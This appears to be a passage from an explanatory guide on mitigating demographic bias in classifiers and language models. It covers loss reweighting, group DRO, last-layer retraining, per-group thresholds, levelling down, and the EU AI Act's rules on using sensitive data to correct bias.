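In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a weighted loss to fine-tune language models to detect biased text. They combined 12 datasets into 46,781 English texts and labelled which of nine characteristics, such as race, religion or disability, each text targeted. One weight in the loss balances the characteristics, and another balances biased and unbiased texts. Smaller fine-tuned models did well overall, but their performance still differed between characteristics and was weaker on texts that targeted several at once.

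### Why weights stop working in models that fit everything

Weighting the loss can have no effect in a large model. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*. Their proof assumes that the training examples are separable, meaning that some setting of the parameters classifies all of them correctly.

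Once every training example is on the right side of the boundary, the classifier can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its parameters. Let *R* be the length of the parameter vector, and *m* an example's margin, which is its distance from the boundary on the correct side. With weight ω, the example's loss is then approximately

ω · e<sup>−*R* · *m*</sup> = e<sup>−*R* · (*m* − log(ω) / *R*)</sup>

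The weight therefore acts like reducing the margin by log(ω) / *R*. A weight of 9 acts like a reduction of 2.2 when *R* is 1, but only 0.022 when *R* is 100. As training continues, *R* grows and the weight's effect shrinks toward zero. The classifier ends up with the boundary it would have reached without weights, which is the one that maximises the smallest margin.

Kini and colleagues respond with a loss that changes the margins themselves. For an example from group *g* with label *y* (+1 or −1) and score *f*(*x*), the loss is

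ω<sub>g</sub> · log(1 + e<sup>ι<sub>g</sub> − Δ<sub>g</sub> · *y* · *f*(*x*)</sup>)

Here ω<sub>g</sub> is the ordinary weight, ι<sub>g</sub> is added to the exponent, and Δ<sub>g</sub> multiplies the score. All three can also depend on the label. In the long run, the weight and the additive term have no effect, but the multiplier does. If Δ is ½ for the minority and 1 for the majority, a minority example needs twice the margin to reach the same loss, so the boundary ends up twice as far from the closest minority examples as from the closest majority ones.

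Early in training, when all scores are near zero, a small multiplier Δ shrinks the minority's gradients and pushes the classifier toward the majority. The additive term can compensate for this, so Kini and colleagues use both. One simulation used 100 training examples, 10% of them from the rare label. Once the model had enough features to fit every example, the multiplier gave a lower error, averaged over the two labels, than the additive term did. Kini and colleagues report that the combined loss also improved results on standard benchmarks.

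The method needs group labels for training but not for prediction. The theorem covers linear models, so it applies most directly to fine-tuning that trains only an output layer on a frozen representation, and only if that layer can fit every example.

### Training on the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

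minimise over θ: max<sub>g</sub> *L*<sub>g</sub>(θ)

The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it whenever that group's loss is high. The developer does not have to choose the weights in advance, but every training example needs a group label.

In the score example, group DRO also gives a threshold of 0.5, because the two errors are equal there. The two methods differ when one group is inherently harder to predict. If the minority's labels are so noisy that its error exceeds the majority's at every threshold, group DRO gives the threshold that minimizes the minority's error, regardless of the majority's error.

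Group DRO is still a form of reweighting, so it has the same weakness in large models. A network that has memorised every example has almost no training loss in any group, so Group DRO has no clear worst group to upweight. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, note that such methods usually need strong regularisation, which limits how closely the model can fit the training data.

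### Retraining only the last layer

Another way round memorisation is to train the whole network on the average loss, freeze the representation, and train a new last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each group. Balancing has an effect again because the last layer has few parameters and the network has not memorised the held-out examples. This works if the representation already contains the information the classifier needs for the minority group.

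Qiao and colleagues developed a version that does not train directly on the group-labelled examples. They train the network on about 90% of the ordinary training data and use the rest to retrain the last layer, with an adjustable weight for each example. A small set with group labels guides the weights. If *g*<sub>i</sub> is the gradient of example *i*'s loss and *g*<sub>target</sub> the gradient of a group's loss in the guiding set, then a small increase in the example's weight changes the group's loss at a rate of

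−*g*<sub>target</sub><sup>T</sup> · *H*<sup>−1</sup> · *g*<sub>i</sub>

The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. It is small enough to invert because only the last layer is trained. The method raises the weights of the examples that would most help the groups with the highest loss, refits the layer and repeats.

Their comparison includes two methods that need fewer group labels. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to training examples with a high loss, which are more likely to come from a minority. SELF looks for examples on which the model disagrees with an auxiliary model, and uses these to retrain the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

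| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| SELF | None | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% | – |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Balanced last layer | Validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Qiao and colleagues' method | Validation data | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% |
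| Balanced sampling of groups | All data | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | All data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 70.0% |

Every remedy beats training on the average loss on every dataset. Retraining one layer does about as well as group DRO and needs far fewer group labels. Differences of a point or two between the remedies mean little, since many of the figures seem to come from separate papers with different set-ups. On CivilComments, no method gets above 72%, which suggests that part of the problem comes from the labels or from how hard the comments are to judge.

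The new method also worked well when Qiao and colleagues mislabelled 40% of the held-out examples. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because nearly all the mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero. The best models did not weight the groups equally, so exact balance is not necessary. But the method lowered average accuracy, and it cannot add information missing from the representation.

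That limit depends on the shortcut. Balanced last-layer retraining raises accuracy on MultiNLI by nearly nine points when negation words define the groups. Ravuru and Srivastava found no benefit on the same dataset when the shortcut was treating sentences with the same words as having the same meaning.

### Setting separate thresholds

Post-processing changes a classifier's decisions after training. The simplest form sets a separate threshold for each group, which completely solves the problem in the score example and needs very little data. A developer with ten minority examples, five for each label, could put the minority's threshold halfway between the two labels' average scores. That threshold would typically be about 0.3 off, and the minority's error would average about 17.1%, still far below 24.8%.

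The example is unusually favourable because the minority's scores follow the same pattern as the majority's, shifted by one point. In general, a pair of thresholds can equalise either the true positive rates or the false positive rates. Equalising both usually requires making some decisions at random or accepting worse performance for one group. The most accurate thresholds can also create a gap between the groups' error rates, as they did when the positive label was rarer in the minority. Using separate thresholds requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, and US lending law may forbid it.

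Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, adapted post-processing to language models that developers can reach only through prompts. They ask the model two kinds of question about each case, such as whether the person earns over $50,000 and, assuming a given answer, what race the person is. They use the probabilities of the possible replies to estimate how likely each combination of group and label is. They use labelled examples to correct these estimates, then train a small classifier on them with a standard fairness method. The method needs group labels for the training examples but not for new cases.

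Estimating the group matters because the most accurate classifier that meets a given fairness criterion depends on the probabilities of both the label and the group. The estimate is a systematic version of the dialect clue that helped the minority in the score example. When Xian and colleagues left out the questions about group, results got worse in nearly all cases. Two of the exceptions were the COMPAS reoffending data and the occupation biographies. On COMPAS, the model was poor at guessing race, so its guesses added little. On the biographies, a person's sex could already be predicted with 87.7% accuracy from the probabilities for 28 occupations.

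In tests with GPT-4o and three open models on five datasets, the method generally gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than no remedy. On the census income data, it reduces each person to four numbers, compared with 97 in the original table and 4,096 in the smallest model's internal representation. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, it beat classifiers trained on either of those. With more data, its performance levelled off and those classifiers overtook it, so the four numbers evidently leave out some useful information.

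Simply asking a model to be fair is much less effective. Atwood and colleagues added requests such as "Please be as fair as possible when making a decision" to their toxicity prompts, in three versions of increasing specificity. They report that harmless comments about Muslims and Jews were still about 40% more likely to be flagged than those about Christians, and conclude that the prompts had little or no effect. (For comments about Muslims, 40% would actually be an improvement on the original 89%.)

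Two other remedies did better in the same study. One adds a penalty during training when the groups' score distributions differ, and the other applies a similar correction after training. Both made false positive rates more equal with little loss in overall performance, and the training penalty usually worked better when the developer was training a classifier anyway. A correction learned on the smaller PaLM 2 model also helped the larger one, though performance fell more.

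### Balancing the wrong groups

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that applying a remedy to the groups that show the gap often fails. They modelled their experiments on the chest X-ray studies in which a gap between men and women may have come from chest drains.

In one of four tasks, a classifier detected fluid around the lungs and could use the presence of a pacemaker as a shortcut. In the training data, the shortcut gave the right answer for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. A classifier that relied on it was less accurate for the second sex, with a gap of nearly 12 points on validation data similar to the training data. The other three tasks had the same setup, using coloured digits, celebrity photographs and online comments. In the final test data, the shortcut did not help predict the right answer for any group.

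Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models with group DRO, balanced sampling and two methods that change the model's design, each with many definitions of the groups. Using the groups that showed the gap lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. The next table shows results for those same groups, averaged over group DRO, balanced sampling and the four tasks:

| Groups used in the remedy | Accuracy on the worse-served group | Accuracy gap |
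|---|---|---|
| None (average loss) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Groups that show the gap | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Combinations of shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Combinations of all three | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Men and women were already equally common, so balanced sampling by sex changed nothing, and the shortcut still gave the right answer for 87.5% of the examples. Balancing the combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis lowers that figure to 50%, so the shortcut no longer helps. Across the tasks, performance correlated strongly (0.73 to 0.97) with how closely balancing by a given grouping could make the training data match the unbiased test data.

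The gains in accuracy far exceed the variation between runs, but the apparent harm from using the wrong groups does not. Most of the average gap comes from the digit task, where the gap was 19 points without any remedy, compared with less than one point on the comments and celebrity photographs. The experiments cover only gaps caused by shortcuts, so they do not show whether balancing by sex helps when the gap arises because there are few examples of women.

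Some errors in the group labels did little harm to group DRO and balanced sampling. Both got worse when more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but still did better than training on the average loss. Splitting groups more finely made no significant difference, so a developer who is unsure which groups matter can probably define them by several attributes together.

### Levelling down

A gap can also close because the classifier gets worse for the better-served group. In the score example, reversing the classifier's decision for a random 13% of the majority would give both groups an error rate of 24.8%. The classifier would make about 80 more mistakes per 1,000 people, and the minority would gain nothing. A penalty on the difference between groups would still fall, because it measures only the gap.

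Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling down in computer vision*, found that existing fairness methods for image classifiers also narrowed gaps by making performance worse across groups, most of all for the best-served. Many of the methods harmed even the most disadvantaged group. They argue that most of these methods suit small models, in which groups compete for limited capacity. A large network can fit all the groups' training examples at once, so there may be no such trade-off to adjust. In their tests, only their own method, which adapts how much it alters and reuses training images, improved results for disadvantaged groups.

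Levelling down is not inevitable, however. Worst-group accuracy can rise only if the group that was worst off improves, and in Qiao and colleagues' comparison it rose from 46.9% to over 80% on CelebA with every remedy. The results probably differ partly because the methods have different objectives. Group DRO and balanced retraining are designed to lower the minority's errors, and raising the majority's errors does not help meet that objective, whereas either change can reduce a penalty on differences between groups. Atwood and colleagues' penalty did not lower overall performance much, but a ratio of false positive rates cannot show whether the rate fell for comments about Muslims or rose for comments about Christians.

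Higher error rates for the majority may be justified when a classifier allocates something scarce. If a city has 100 homes to give out, a stricter threshold for men frees homes for women. But in medical diagnosis, missing a disease in more men does not help any woman. In either case, a developer can detect levelling down by comparing each group's error rates before and after the remedy.

### Working without group labels

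Developers often have no group labels for their training data. The results for SELF suggest that they can still do much better than training on the average loss, at least when a strong shortcut causes the gap. Without any group labels, SELF matched the best methods on Waterbirds but trailed them by about five points on CelebA and eight on MultiNLI. Just Train Twice needs group labels only in the validation data, to choose settings, but Alloula and colleagues found that its success depended on which groups they used for that choice. Developers without any group labels can sometimes choose a model by worst-class accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy.

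These methods treat an example's difficulty for the model as a sign that it belongs to a neglected group. Mislabelled examples are difficult too, so the methods could emphasise errors in the data. Without any group labels, a developer also cannot measure whether the gap closed. A small sample with group labels is therefore useful even if it is only used for testing, and part of it can also be used for last-layer retraining.

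### What EU law permits

Collecting such labels can conflict with data protection law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and education, to check their data for bias and correct it. Article 10(5) of the original Act, discussed in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024), let these providers use sensitive personal data for this purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader provision, Article 4a. The changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

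Article 4a still covers providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. For the newly covered organisations, the possible bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article allows them to look for bias but does not require it.

Everyone who relies on the article may use sensitive data only where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, a standard that the final agreement reinstated, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. They must also meet all of these conditions:

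- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
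- Its records explain why using the data was necessary.

The restrictions apply to what EU law calls special categories of data. According to the annotated copy of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a*, these cover a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, along with genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Sex and age are not on the list. An EU organisation checking a housing model for gaps between groups would need this exception to use its clients' race, but could use their sex under the ordinary rules on personal data.

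Two of the conditions could make long-term monitoring difficult. The ban on access by other parties, read literally, would stop an organisation from sharing its clients' race or religion with an outside auditor. And an organisation that deletes these labels after correcting a gap may have to collect them again to check whether the next round of fine-tuning has reopened the gap.
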